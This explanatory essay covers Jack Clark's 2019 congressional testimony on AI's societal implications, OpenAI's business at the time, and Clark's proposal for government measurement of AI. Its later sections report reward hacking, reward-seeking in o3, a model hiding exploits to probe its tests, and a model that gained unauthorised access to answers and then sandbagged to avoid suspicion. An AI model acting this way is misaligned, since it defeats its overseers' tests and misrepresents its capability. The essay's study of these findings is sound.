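# Jack Clark's 2019 testimony to the House Science Committee on the societal and ethical implications of AI

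## The hearing, the witnesses and OpenAI's position in June 2019

On 26 June 2019 Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco, testified before the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology about the societal and ethical implications of AI. He was one of four witnesses. Clark told the committee that AI systems had become "good enough" to deploy widely but still failed for some people and in some settings, and he asked the federal government to build its own capacity to measure and forecast the technology. How much weight to give his testimony depends partly on two circumstances. The committee was preparing to write AI legislation, and OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit laboratory, had just set up a for-profit company.

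### The hearing and its record

Congressional committees hold hearings to gather information, which they often use to shape legislation, according to *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research office. In the House, a witness normally files a written statement in advance and gives only a brief summary of it aloud. Members then have five minutes each for questions. Afterwards the committee usually publishes a transcript, often with the witnesses' written answers to questions that members sent later. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) describes this procedure as it stood four years before Clark's appearance, and Hudiburg's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) describes much the same procedure six years after it.

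The hearing ran from 10 a.m. to 12:03 p.m. on 26 June in the Rayburn House Office Building. Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, chaired it. Each witness had five minutes to speak, and then sixteen members, including Johnson, questioned them in turn. Johnson held the record open for two weeks for additions. The printed record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), contains the members' opening statements, the oral and written statements of all four witnesses, the discussion, and an appendix of answers to post-hearing questions. Clark's answers begin on page 123.

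Clark's written and oral statements overlap but differ. The written statement has 23 footnotes and most of his examples, including a boat-racing program that collected points without finishing the race. Only the oral statement includes his suggestion to label widely used datasets so that people know what they are using. Anyone citing what Clark "told Congress" therefore needs to check which part of the record it comes from.

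### The panel

The witnesses spoke in this order:

- Meredith Whittaker was co-founder and co-director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social implications of AI, and had worked in the technology industry for more than a decade.
- Jack Clark was policy director of OpenAI.
- Joy Buolamwini was founder of the Algorithmic Justice League and a graduate researcher at MIT who had tested commercial facial analysis systems for racial and gender bias.
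- Georgia Tourassi was director of the Health Data Sciences Institute at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory, where she worked on AI for cancer diagnosis and treatment.

The official record of the hearing lists four witnesses, including Buolamwini, whom some summaries leave out. *House Science Committee Explores the Ethical and Social Implications of AI* (Anderson, 2019), an account for the Computing Research Association, also lists all four. Leaving Buolamwini out hides a link between her testimony and Clark's. When Clark wrote that commercial image systems made more errors on women with darker skin, he cited a study that Buolamwini had co-written with Inioluwa Deborah Raji.

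Clark was the only witness from a private company that develops AI. The committee had heard from OpenAI before. The charter for the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a hearing held exactly a year earlier, lists the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, as a witness. The earlier hearings had dealt mostly with the technology and its promise. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said in 2019 that in four years of hearing about AI the committee had only touched on its ethics.

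### Federal AI policy in the first half of 2019

On 11 February 2019 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), which launched the American AI Initiative. He directed agencies that carry out or fund research to treat AI as a budget priority, though he named no sum, and to give outside researchers better access to federal data. He also called for a plan within 180 days for federal work on technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems.

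The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was assigned to write that plan. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurements and standards and generally does not regulate companies. The 180 days ran until 10 August, so NIST had about six weeks left to complete the plan when Clark urged the committee to give it a larger part in testing AI.

The White House had also updated its 2016 plan for federal AI research days before the hearing, with the National Science & Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). The new plan carried over seven recommendations from 2016 and added one on partnerships between government, universities and industry, according to *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019), a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group.

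Johnson (2019), in *Chairwoman Johnson’s Opening Statement for AI Ethics Hearing*, called the order and the plan important steps but said that the United States could not lead in AI without being willing to invest. She also objected that both documents, where they mentioned ethics at all, treated it "as an add-on rather than an integral component of all AI R&D".

Johnson's second complaint fits the order better than the plan. Trump's order repeatedly refers to civil liberties, privacy and public trust, but it never uses the word "ethics". The plan has an entire strategy on the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, as EPIC noted at the time, so "when mentioning it at all" was unfair to the plan. Johnson could still have replied that a separate strategy treats ethics as an add-on, since she wanted ethics to be part of every research programme from the start.

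Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, filled in for Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, and was more satisfied with the administration. In his opening statement, posted by the committee's Republicans, Baird welcomed the priority the administration was giving AI research and announced that the committee would work "over the next few months" on bipartisan legislation to support a national AI strategy. He expected NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, all under the committee's jurisdiction, to lead the government's efforts. This made the committee a sensible place for Clark to bring his proposals, since it planned to legislate and could write NIST's duties into law.

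### Jack Clark

Clark was a journalist before he moved into AI policy. Before joining OpenAI, he covered neural networks, the kind of program behind most recent advances in AI, for Bloomberg, and large computer systems for the technology news site The Register. These details come from his profile at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where he was a research fellow while working at OpenAI. He also wrote a weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, and later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Two weeks before the hearing, he had explained the staged release of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to another House committee, but he did not mention GPT-2 on 26 June.

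Of Clark's roles, his seat on the steering committee of the AI Index, a Stanford initiative that collects data on the progress and impact of AI, bears most directly on his testimony. Clark (2019) reported in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* that he had spent more than two years trying to find out which AI systems organisations were using, and that the data were "piecemeal and partial". Companies and agencies had little reason to disclose what they deployed, and often the only evidence was a vendor's press release, a news report or a leak. Clark asked government to measure AI publicly because he had tried to do so from outside and found he could not do it well.

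### Footnote 23 and OpenAI's business

Near the end of his written statement, Clark explained why technology companies are cautious when they talk to governments. If officials lack the staff for a detailed discussion, he wrote, companies reasonably worry that a misunderstanding will lead to bad policy. In footnote 23, he added that he could be blunt partly because "the organization I work for does not deploy commercial products into the world". OpenAI therefore had no business that regulators might harm in response to his testimony.

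The footnote's statement about products was correct on the day of the hearing, but its inference about interests was already doubtful, because OpenAI had changed its legal form three and a half months earlier.

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above it would go to the original nonprofit, whose board kept control. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

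OpenAI made the change because of the cost of computing. It expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, staff and supercomputers. Clark's testimony included the figure behind that expectation. OpenAI had found that, among the systems it analyzed, the total amount of calculation used to train an AI system had grown 300,000-fold in six years. Clark presented this to Congress as evidence of how fast AI was moving, and it also meant higher computing costs for OpenAI.

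The same announcement supported what Clark wrote about products. OpenAI said it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had built safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could outdo human experts across many fields. Still, most of OpenAI's staff now worked for a company with investors, and policy was one of that company's three main areas of work. Clark did not mention the new structure or the investors in either of his statements. House disclosure rules did not require him to, since the "truth in testimony" rule, as the Congressional Research Service described it in 2015, covered federal grants and contracts but not private investment.

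On 22 July 2019, less than four weeks after the hearing, Microsoft (2019) announced a partnership with OpenAI and a $1 billion investment in the company. In its own announcement, OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but rejected this because it "would mean changing our focus". Instead, it would license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising it. OpenAI did not say when the talks began, so the timing alone does not show that Clark knew of them when he testified.

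On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) opened a service that let outside developers send text to its GPT-3 language models and get text back. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, called the service the laboratory's first step into the corporate world. OpenAI now said that commercial products were one way to secure enough funding, a course it had rejected eleven months earlier. In September OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

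Clark's statement about products remained true for just under a year. His claim that OpenAI had no business to protect was weak even in June 2019, because a company that has promised its investors a possible return has an interest in future regulation before it sells anything. This does not mean the testimony was insincere, since Clark used two of OpenAI's own systems as examples of failure, which a cautious corporate witness would probably have avoided. But his footnote is poor evidence that he spoke without a commercial interest, so his arguments have to be judged on their merits.

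### Machine learning, training data and benchmarks

Clark confined his testimony to *machine learning*, the branch of AI behind most of the field's recent progress. In machine learning, a computer derives rules from examples that a person supplies, whereas in conventional programming a person writes the rules.

One of Clark's examples was a farm system that labels fruit as safe or rotten. To build one, engineers first gather many photographs of fruit and mark each as safe or rotten. These marked photographs are the *training data*. The program assigns a label to each photograph, and the learning algorithm compares that label with the correct one and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the engineers can use the program on new photographs. The program learns about fruit only from the training data, so if the data include no green apples, it may label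 green apples poorly.

Clark also described *reinforcement learning*, which uses trial and error instead of marked examples. Engineers put a program in a simulator and give it an objective. In Clark's example, the program has to fly a plane to Spain in a flight simulator. When it fails, the engineers restart the simulator, and after many attempts the program learns to complete the flight. By 2018 researchers had used the method to train programs that competed with people at complex video games, but Clark said such systems were still mostly in laboratories in 2019.

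A *benchmark* is a fixed test that researchers use to score and compare systems. Clark cited ImageNet, a competition in recognising objects in pictures. The system produces five labels for each picture, and its answer counts as correct if one of them is right. Clark reported that the success rate rose from about 72% in 2010 to above 97% in 2017. On a major speech recognition benchmark, accuracy rose from 84% in 2011 to 95% in 2017.

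Clark cited scores like these as evidence that AI had gone from "barely usable" to "good enough". But the scores only measure performance on the pictures and recordings in the test. Clark warned that performance can drop when a system is used on people from groups not covered by its training data, or even on household products common in poor countries.

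## Clark's account of how AI systems fail

Clark started from the premise that some AI systems had become "good enough" to deploy, and he asked whom they were good enough for and what they were good enough at.

### Average accuracy and the people it leaves out

The progress Clark cited on AI benchmarks is more striking when expressed as error rates. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from about 28% in 2010 to under 3% in 2017. In speech recognition, it fell from 16% in 2011 to 5% in 2017. Clark put the turning point at around 2017, when Google began to describe itself as an "AI first" company.

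A system can have a low average error rate and still work badly for one group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the pictures in a test come from rich countries and 5% from poor ones. A system that gets 2% of the rich-country pictures and 22% of the poor-country pictures wrong has an overall error rate of only 3%.

Clark gave real cases of this kind in his oral statement to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. He cited image systems that failed on products from poor countries and voice recognition that did very badly with heavily accented English. Buolamwini tested an Amazon facial analysis product and found an error rate of 0% for white men and 31% for women of colour.

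Clark traced these gaps to value judgments about who goes into the dataset and what task the system should perform. He thought the people making those judgments came from too narrow a range of backgrounds.

### The 300,000-fold figure

Clark compared the 300,000-fold growth in training compute over six years with Moore's law, which he said would have produced a 12-fold increase "over this same period". He described Moore's law as a doubling of computer capability every 18 months. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since six years allows four doublings, or a 16-fold increase. A 12-fold increase takes about 3.6 doublings, or about 5.4 years.

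AI's 300,000-fold growth over the shorter period, 5.4 years, amounts to about 18.2 doublings, since 2^18.2 is roughly 300,000. That is one doubling about every 3.5 months.

OpenAI published that rate in May 2018. Its original wording, preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave a 3.5-month doubling time "since 2012" and the same 12-fold comparison with Moore's law. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, from 2017, were the systems at either end of the period, about five years apart, according to Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018). Clark seems to have rounded this up to six years and kept the 12, which made the growth sound slower than it was. A later version of the page, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), gives a 3.4-month doubling time and uses a two-year doubling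 time for Moore's law, which would yield only a 7-fold increase.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates AlexNet's compute at about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. A 300,000-fold increase puts the largest system at about 1,700 petaflop/s-days. The researchers aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. If their estimate was three times too low for AlexNet and three times too high for the largest system, the growth would still be about 33,000-fold.

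OpenAI's measurements were narrower than Clark's written statement suggests. He wrote of the "total amount of computational resources" that went into developing AI systems, but OpenAI compared individual training runs, and included only well-known ones that used a lot of compute for their time. His oral testimony, which referred to "certain AI systems", was closer to what OpenAI measured. OpenAI also warned that cost would eventually limit the trend, which depended mostly on developers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

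Clark concluded from the 300,000-fold increase in compute that AI might advance faster than people expected, because nobody has a good intuition for growth that large. He also concluded that AI's technical weaknesses might "scale up" with compute, unless researchers found smarter algorithms and society found better ways to govern the organisations that develop AI.

### Three classes of failure

In his written statement, Clark sorted failures by cause. A *process failure* comes from how people built, tested or deployed a system. Typically, the system encounters something in use that its developers had not prepared it for. Clark expected such failures to be severe because AI systems adapt badly to surprises.

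Clark gave two examples, both commercial products. Google Photos labelled a black man as a gorilla, which Clark thought probably happened because Google had gathered too little data and had not tested enough before release. He also cited a STAT News report that IBM's Watson healthcare system sometimes recommended "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments. He blamed badly chosen data and a poor process for collecting people's opinions on which treatments worked.

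A *learning-algorithm failure* comes from the learning method or from the objective that people gave it. Some of Clark's examples show brittleness. Changing a picture in ways that no person would notice can make an image system fail, and researchers call the altered pictures *adversarial examples*. In one study, researchers pasted an elephant into a normal image, and the system misidentified other things in the picture.

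In the rest of his examples, AI systems pursued their objectives in unintended ways. OpenAI trained a simulated robot arm to move a hockey puck across a table, but the arm learned to move the whole table instead. Other researchers trained a four-legged simulated creature to carry a ball on its back. It dropped the ball into a leg joint and wriggled across the floor, which kept the ball from falling to the ground. A game-playing program killed itself at the end of level one to avoid losing in level two.

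Clark thought many of the hardest problems combined both causes, and he gave recommendation engines as an example. A company that wants to show people videos they will like may train its system to maximise engagement. The system then promotes whatever holds attention, which can include extremist material. The company has chosen a bad objective and has also failed to study how its product affects users.

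The classes overlap, as Clark partly acknowledged when he called them "broad but related". People choose a system's objective, so a bad objective is also a fault in how they built the system. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. More and better pictures would probably have helped Google Photos, but more training would only have made the hockey robot better at moving the table.

### Why the boat kept circling

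Clark's best-known example came from a boat-racing video game. OpenAI wanted a program that won races, but trained it to maximise points because points usually went with winning. The program learned to steer the boat in circles in a lagoon, where the boat, though on fire, kept hitting the same high-scoring items.

Circling in the lagoon earns more points than racing, as an example with invented scores illustrates. Suppose a boat that follows the course finishes in 100 seconds with 200 points, and the race then ends. A boat that heads for the lagoon arrives after 10 seconds with 20 points, then circles every 5 seconds and collects 30 points each time. After 100 seconds, it has completed 18 circles and has 20 + 18 × 30 = 560 points.

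In early attempts the boat steers almost at random. Sometimes it strays into the lagoon and scores well, so the algorithm makes the moves that led there more likely. In later attempts the boat reaches the lagoon sooner and circles more tightly. The fire doesn't lower the score, so nothing in training discourages it.

An obvious repair is a bonus for finishing. How large it must be depends on how long the game lets a boat keep circling:

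| Time limit | Points for finishing | Points for circling | Bonus needed to make finishing pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 seconds | 200 | 560 | more than 360 |
| 200 seconds | 200 | 1,160 | more than 960 |
| 300 seconds | 200 | 1,760 | more than 1,560 |

A designer who knows about the lagoon can work out the bonus, but OpenAI's designers did not know about it until the boat found it. Clark similarly said that safety equipment might stop the hockey robot from moving the table, but that the behaviour was a sign that training could produce other surprises.

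### Sherman's question about self-awareness and ambition

None of these failures requires a machine with goals of its own, a possibility two members asked about near the end of the hearing. Don Beyer raised what he called "the Skynet question", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, and asked Buolamwini whether people should worry about consciousness emerging in AI. She answered that this worry "sometimes misses the real-world issues of dumb AI". A recent study had found that pedestrian-tracking systems missed children more often than adults, and she thought badly trained systems like these were the ones leading to deaths. Beyer agreed that such harms mattered but said good leaders also had to consider the long term.

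Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, soon returned to the subject. He compared humanity to the Neanderthals, who fared badly when a more intelligent species arrived. Sherman considered a survival instinct the important property. He said a bug tries to stay alive, whereas a computer "doesn't seem to care" when somebody unplugs it. He asked what percentage of AI research went into detecting and preventing self-awareness and ambition.

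Clark gave no percentage, but said that OpenAI had a safety team. Much of its work, he said, dealt with computers that achieve an objective in ways that are "incredibly harmful to people", because the algorithms are "kind of dumb". One remedy he described was to have systems learn values from people. Sherman interrupted: "Learning values is nice. What are you doing to prevent self-awareness and ambition?" When Clark tried again, Sherman said he wanted a tool that did not try to affect the world, rather than "a really nice new form of intelligence" to replace him.

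Sherman was right that Clark had answered a different question. He objected to AI acting on its own initiative, which even a system with excellent values might do. But he also linked initiative to self-awareness. The boat pursued points relentlessly without being self-aware, so preventing self-awareness would not have stopped it. Clark's answer dealt with the part of the problem that engineers could already observe. Sherman was less fair to Buolamwini, whom he accused of dismissing the issue. She had said that worry about conscious AI *sometimes* misses present harm, and both dangers can be real.

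### Do weaknesses grow with compute?

Clark's prediction about scale is easier to test in 2026 than it was in 2019. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes "reward hacking", which is taking unintended actions that earn a high reward, from "reward-seeking", which is reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. The boat was reward hacking, but it had no concept of what was scoring it, so it was not reward-seeking.

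Meinke is one of the researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI who looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took copies of the model saved earlier and later in a capabilities training run with no safety training. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents in which the grader, the automated process that scores a model during training, rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained another version on documents that reversed the two preferences. Then they gave the models a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

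The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. The earlier copy did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap between the two conditions had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

A model told only that graders like a certain style might adopt it because it infers that users like it too. That innocent explanation no longer applies when the documents say the grader and somebody else want different things, and the model follows the grader. The researchers also ran 14 coding evaluations with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to follow the grader grew over the training run, while its tendency to follow other authorities, when they were set against each other, changed comparatively little.

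This fits Clark's prediction, since the later copy had received more training compute. But the result comes from one training run, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find it, so more training evidently does not produce reward-seeking in every model.

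Not all weaknesses grow with compute. Clark linked progress in image recognition to rising compute, and the ImageNet error rate fell about ninefold over the same period. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Clark could reply that he had allowed for smarter algorithms, but that exception makes his prediction hard to refute, because any improvement can count as a smarter algorithm. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that extra compute reduces some errors but can make a system with a faulty objective better at exploiting the fault.

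### Were learning-algorithm failures a long-term problem?

In 2019 Clark judged process failures "more numerous and consequential" than failures of algorithms, which he thought "may be significant in the long-term". That was reasonable for reinforcement learning, which was then little used outside research, but less reasonable for recommendation engines, which were already widely used and whose failures, by his own account, came partly from the objective they were given.

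Problems that Clark had placed in the long term appeared within seven years of his testimony. The cases that Højmark and colleagues collected include an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. Its cheating rate was the highest METR had detected in any public model under that test set-up. Anthropic documented a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

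These cases show that algorithm failures are no longer confined to video games, but because they come from tests and training, they do not show that such failures now harm more people than process failures do. They also address Sherman's question, but only partly. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. The second would be much closer to what Sherman called ambition, but their measurement cannot distinguish the two.

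### Are technical problems easier than social ones?

Clark said that technical issues were going to be easier than questions about who deploys AI and whom it helps or watches. He made this claim only in his oral statement and qualified it with "in a sense." Whittaker had just given the best argument for his view. She said that even a perfectly accurate system for monitoring vulnerable people would raise questions of power and basic freedoms. Better engineering can remove a system's errors without settling those questions.

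But reward gaming has turned out to be a persistent technical problem. Developers can read the reasoning that a model writes out, but a model may take its grader into account without writing anything about it. The evidence that Højmark and colleagues review includes Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

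Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever the grader rewards can behave identically throughout training. Both then get the same score, so training does not favour the first. Developers can add tests in which the two should behave differently, but a model that recognises the test can give the expected answer.

Højmark and colleagues did not measure how hard the social problems are, so none of this disproves Clark's comparison, but it does make "easier" a poor guide to which problems should take priority.

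## The proposal that government measure and forecast AI

Clark did not expect technical fixes alone to solve these problems. He mainly proposed that government gather information about AI, and his written statement called for "the equivalent of a publicly funded weather forecasting service" for the technology. He thought a modest investment would let government measure AI for itself and foresee some problems.

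### How the service would work

Clark proposed that the government track AI as a weather service tracks the weather, by collecting data from many places, making forecasts and publishing them for everyone. The data would be research papers, benchmark scores and information on the systems that companies and agencies had deployed. NIST, or a similar agency, would develop tests with academic researchers, who had already built many suitable datasets. It would then test products regularly and tell the public what they did well, what they did badly and, "most crucially, who they're failing".

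Suppose NIST buys a voice recognition product, plays it recordings of people with different accents and counts the words it gets wrong for each group. In this invented example, the product gets 4% of words wrong for the most common accent and 20% wrong for a heavier one. Six months later NIST repeats the test and finds 2% and 18%. Comparing the two tests shows that the product has improved for both groups, but that its error rate for the heavier accent is now nine times its rate for the most common one, up from five times.

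Research papers and benchmark scores give earlier notice, because they show what researchers can do before anyone sells it.

The service would be weakest on deployed systems, because NIST can buy a voice product but not a scoring system that an employer runs privately on its own staff. Clark knew from the AI Index how few organisations disclose such systems. When Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, asked how the country was underprepared, he said that the existing data was "born out of industry, which has its own biases".

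The comparison with weather is also limited because a company that knows what is in a public test can train its product to pass it, whereas publishing a forecast does not change the weather.

### Clark's requests and the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act

Clark asked the federal government to:

- build a bias test suite, a collection of datasets for checking whether a system works equally well for different people and objects;
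- continuously test machine learning systems on sale or in use for harmful failures such as bias;
- be more open about which AI systems federal agencies buy and use, so that academics could study the effects;
- give academic AI research new money, not money taken from other science;
- consider the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which would have increased NIST's funding.

U.S. Senators Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* on 21 May 2019. Under the bill, NIST would have developed measurements and standards for AI and modernised the infrastructure for benchmarking it. NIST would have had a year to bring together experts from government, industry and universities, and two years to report to Congress on what it had learned from them.

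The bill authorised $40 million a year for this work from 2020 to 2024, or $200 million in all. A House version recommended $90 million a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019), a summary by FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress has to provide the money separately.

The Senate bill matched Clark's plan only loosely. It tied NIST's measurements to the "commercial development" of AI, and it did not require NIST to test products on sale or to publish which people they worked poorly for. It would have assigned research on forecasting AI's capabilities to the National Science Foundation instead of NIST. NIST's $40 million was also much less than the $300 million a year for the Department of Energy.

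### Why measure first?

Clark made his broadest argument for measurement in reply to Don Beyer, who asked what would happen when AI was running the rest of people's lives. Clark expected AI systems to become more capable and people to give them more autonomy, so he wanted to "build institutions today that will be robust to really powerful AI systems". An agency that tests today's systems would already have staff, methods and past results when stronger systems arrived.

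The proposal's weak point is that skill in measuring one AI system may not carry over to another. Counting a face recognition program's mistakes is very different from testing whether a model can break into a computer network, so an agency with years of practice at the first task might have to start almost from scratch on the second.

Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, asked how federal agencies could get tools to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of real people. Clark replied that "we could have had a conversation about deep fakes 2 years ago" by looking at the research literature, and that similar challenges were on the way. This argument relies on hindsight, because anyone reading the literature in 2017 would have seen many promising techniques and had to guess which would cause trouble.

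Still, Clark had raised the problem of faked videos fairly early. In April 2018 he told a House oversight subcommittee that people were putting celebrities' faces into pornographic films, and asked what would happen if someone did the same to a politician. Fourteen months later, Gonzalez was asking how to detect such fakes. At least one part of Congress had therefore received the warning, which suggests that Congress needed both more information and someone whose job was to follow up on it.

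Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, asked what AI would mean for jobs and whether the effects would fall evenly across regions, ethnic groups and sexes. Clark said that nobody on the panel could give her a number. Forecasts he had cited in 2018 disagreed on whether AI would add or eliminate jobs overall. For 2020, the research firm Gartner expected AI to destroy 1.8 million jobs and create 2.3 million, a net gain of 500,000, while the World Economic Forum expected a net loss of about 5 million.

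Clark suggested studying the economic effects of existing automation, such as automated image analysis, and how readily new technologies could spread. He wanted this done before Congress considered what to teach children.

Whittaker had answered the same question by describing software that assessed job applicants' facial movements, monitored call-centre workers' tone of voice and set productivity rates in Amazon's warehouses. She did not give Sherrill an estimate of how many jobs would disappear, but her examples showed that employers were already using AI to control workers, which Congress could have acted on without an employment forecast.

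### Legal duties and independent money

Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, asked how to persuade developers to build in safety when users might not notice the benefit. Clark suggested benchmarks and competitions, perhaps for the least biased system, because technologists "always love competing with each other". Whittaker added that companies should be liable for the harm their systems do. Liability is harder for a company to ignore than a bad score that it thinks its customers will not care about.

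Whittaker (2019), in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, asked Congress to require algorithmic impact assessments before government or private companies acquire or use an AI system. Clark had also mentioned these assessments, but as a tool for government, academia and industry to develop together. Whittaker also wanted the people most affected to take part in the review, companies to tell consumers which AI systems helped make decisions about them, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection.

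Whittaker's most contested request was that companies waive trade secrecy where it blocks oversight. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, doubted that this was practical when American companies were competing with China. She replied that companies would not have to disclose everything, and that the waiver would apply only to independent auditors, researchers looking for bias and inaccuracy, and people examining how customers use a system.

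A case from Arkansas shows why she wanted such access. The state used an automated system to decide how much home care chronically ill people received. An error left many of them with too little, and some could not get food or turn over in bed. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and eventually audited the system. A test suite for products on sale would probably have missed the error, because it was in a system that one state used for its own decisions.

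Whittaker also argued that a system can harm people without making technical errors. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a program to help decide whether to detain immigrants or release them on bond. In 2017 ICE changed it to always recommend detention. That year, ICE detained more than 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history, over three times as many as the year before. The fault lay in how ICE had decided to use the program, and a test that only compared recommendations for different groups would have missed it because everyone got the same recommendation.

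Clark conceded part of this when McNerney asked whether his recommendations would ensure that AI reflected a broader set of values. He called them "necessary but not sufficient", and said he had no further suggestions but suspected that others existed. That description was fair, since public tests could supply some of the evidence a court needs to hold a company liable for what its system did. But nothing on Clark's list would have required a company to fix a system that performed badly.

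Government measurements can be biased too. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019) reported that about 82% of the people in a face dataset produced by NIST had lighter skin and about 63% were male. Buolamwini wanted Congress to require NIST to carry out *intersectional* audits, which report results for combinations such as darker-skinned women instead of for skin type and sex separately.

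Buolamwini also wanted research money that did not depend on the companies under study. Amazon executives had publicly attacked her findings about their product, and Amazon was sponsoring research on AI fairness with the National Science Foundation. She proposed a 0.5% tax on the revenue of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple, which would raise more than $4 billion, about a hundred times what the Senate bill authorised for NIST each year. The tax would stop a company from choosing which critics to fund, though someone in government would still have to decide who received the money.

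### From public tests to confidential ones

Clark had argued for measurement since at least April 2018, when he told the oversight subcommittee that companies were keeping the performance of self-driving cars secret, that robotics had no standard test environments, and that there was little coordinated evaluation of whether AI was ready for fields such as healthcare. He suggested making one agency the "pre-eminent measurer of AI" and thought NIST was a logical choice. He also raised the possibility of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced more than 700 reports on technology between 1972 and 1995.

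*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) sets out the proposal most fully. Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote it with Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. They distinguished *measurement*, which means gathering information to reduce uncertainty, from *monitoring*, which means repeating measurements over time. They proposed starting with small pilot projects, such as tracking AI spending by sector, recording cases of harm and finding out whom existing datasets leave out. Contractors could do some of the work, but government would set the aims and keep the core data and tools.

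Whittlestone and Clark did not want officials to have more access to a company's systems than an ordinary customer has. That made the plan easier for companies to accept, but it left Whittaker's objection about trade secrecy unanswered. They also predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap between what companies and governments knew would grow, lawmakers would react to surprises with hurried laws, and private money would pay for measurements that suited commercial interests.

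In February 2024 Clark also raised the issue of cost, telling the Science Committee that training a leading AI system had cost $10,000 to $100,000 before 2020, and $50 million to $100 million in 2022 and 2023. He supported the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers computing power and data, partly because it could become a "legitimate third-party" for judging whether models were safe. Anthropic already gave free or subsidised access to its models to researchers it chose, mostly people working on safety, but Clark admitted he did not know whether theirs was the best research to support.

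In September 2025, Clark answered questions from members of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (*Questions for the Record*, Clark 2025). He now wanted the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, to look for capabilities that threaten national security. He asked Congress to make the centre permanent, fund staff with security and technical expertise, and consider giving it more access to classified computers.

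This was a considerable change from 2019, when Clark asked for public results showing which people ordinary products didn't work well for. Keeping tests confidential makes sense for biological weapons, because published questions could help an attacker, and it makes the tests harder for developers to train for. But it also makes it harder for the public to check the tester's work.

The same answers show why Congress needed its own tester. Anthropic had asked a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, 24 questions about biological weapons. The model refused to answer 4, whereas two of Anthropic's models refused 13 and 12. Clark reported these results while urging Congress to restrict DeepSeek's access to advanced chips. The figures may well be right, but they came from a company with an interest in the outcome, which is close to what Whittlestone and Clark had predicted.

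### What became of the requests

The Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act did not advance after the Senate referred it to the commerce committee. A House bill, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020), followed in March 2020. Congress enacted the *National AI Initiative Act* (2021) on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The law required the president to set up a national AI initiative and created research and funding programmes at several agencies. It also directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

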